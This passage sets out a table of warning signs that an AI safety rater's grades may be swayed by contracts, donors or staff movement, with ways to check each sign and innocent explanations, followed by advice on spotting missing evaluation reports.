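| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
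|---|---|---|
| Awards multiply while the number of graded companies stays the same | Count the awards and winners in each edition | The field has new risks to measure |
| A company's grade rises after it signs a contract with the rater | Compare the contract date with the grades before and after, and with another rater's | The company improved, or was already improving |
| The method changes after a company refuses to answer | Compare the dates, then recalculate the old grades under the new rule | The old rule rewarded silence |
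| The rater withholds findings or announces a report that never appears | Read the redaction statement and list the evaluations that the rater or developer has announced | The evidence would help attackers |
| The rater stops naming its donors or clients | Compare its accounts and funding pages from year to year | A donor has a real need for privacy |
| Staff leave to join a company they graded | Compare old staff lists with people's current jobs | Few employers need their skills |

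One warning sign proves little, but two close together are more worrying. If a developer refuses to answer in March, the rater changes its rule in May and the developer signs a testing contract in July, someone should ask the rater for the relevant emails. The reply is informative because a rater that changed its rule for good reasons can usually produce a dated document explaining them, and can show what the grades would have been under the old rule.

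Missing information is the hardest sign to notice. A reader can start with the developers' announcements, which often name the evaluators they work with, and look for a report from each. If an evaluator has published no report after six months, the reader can ask whether it finished the work and whether its contract allows it to answer.
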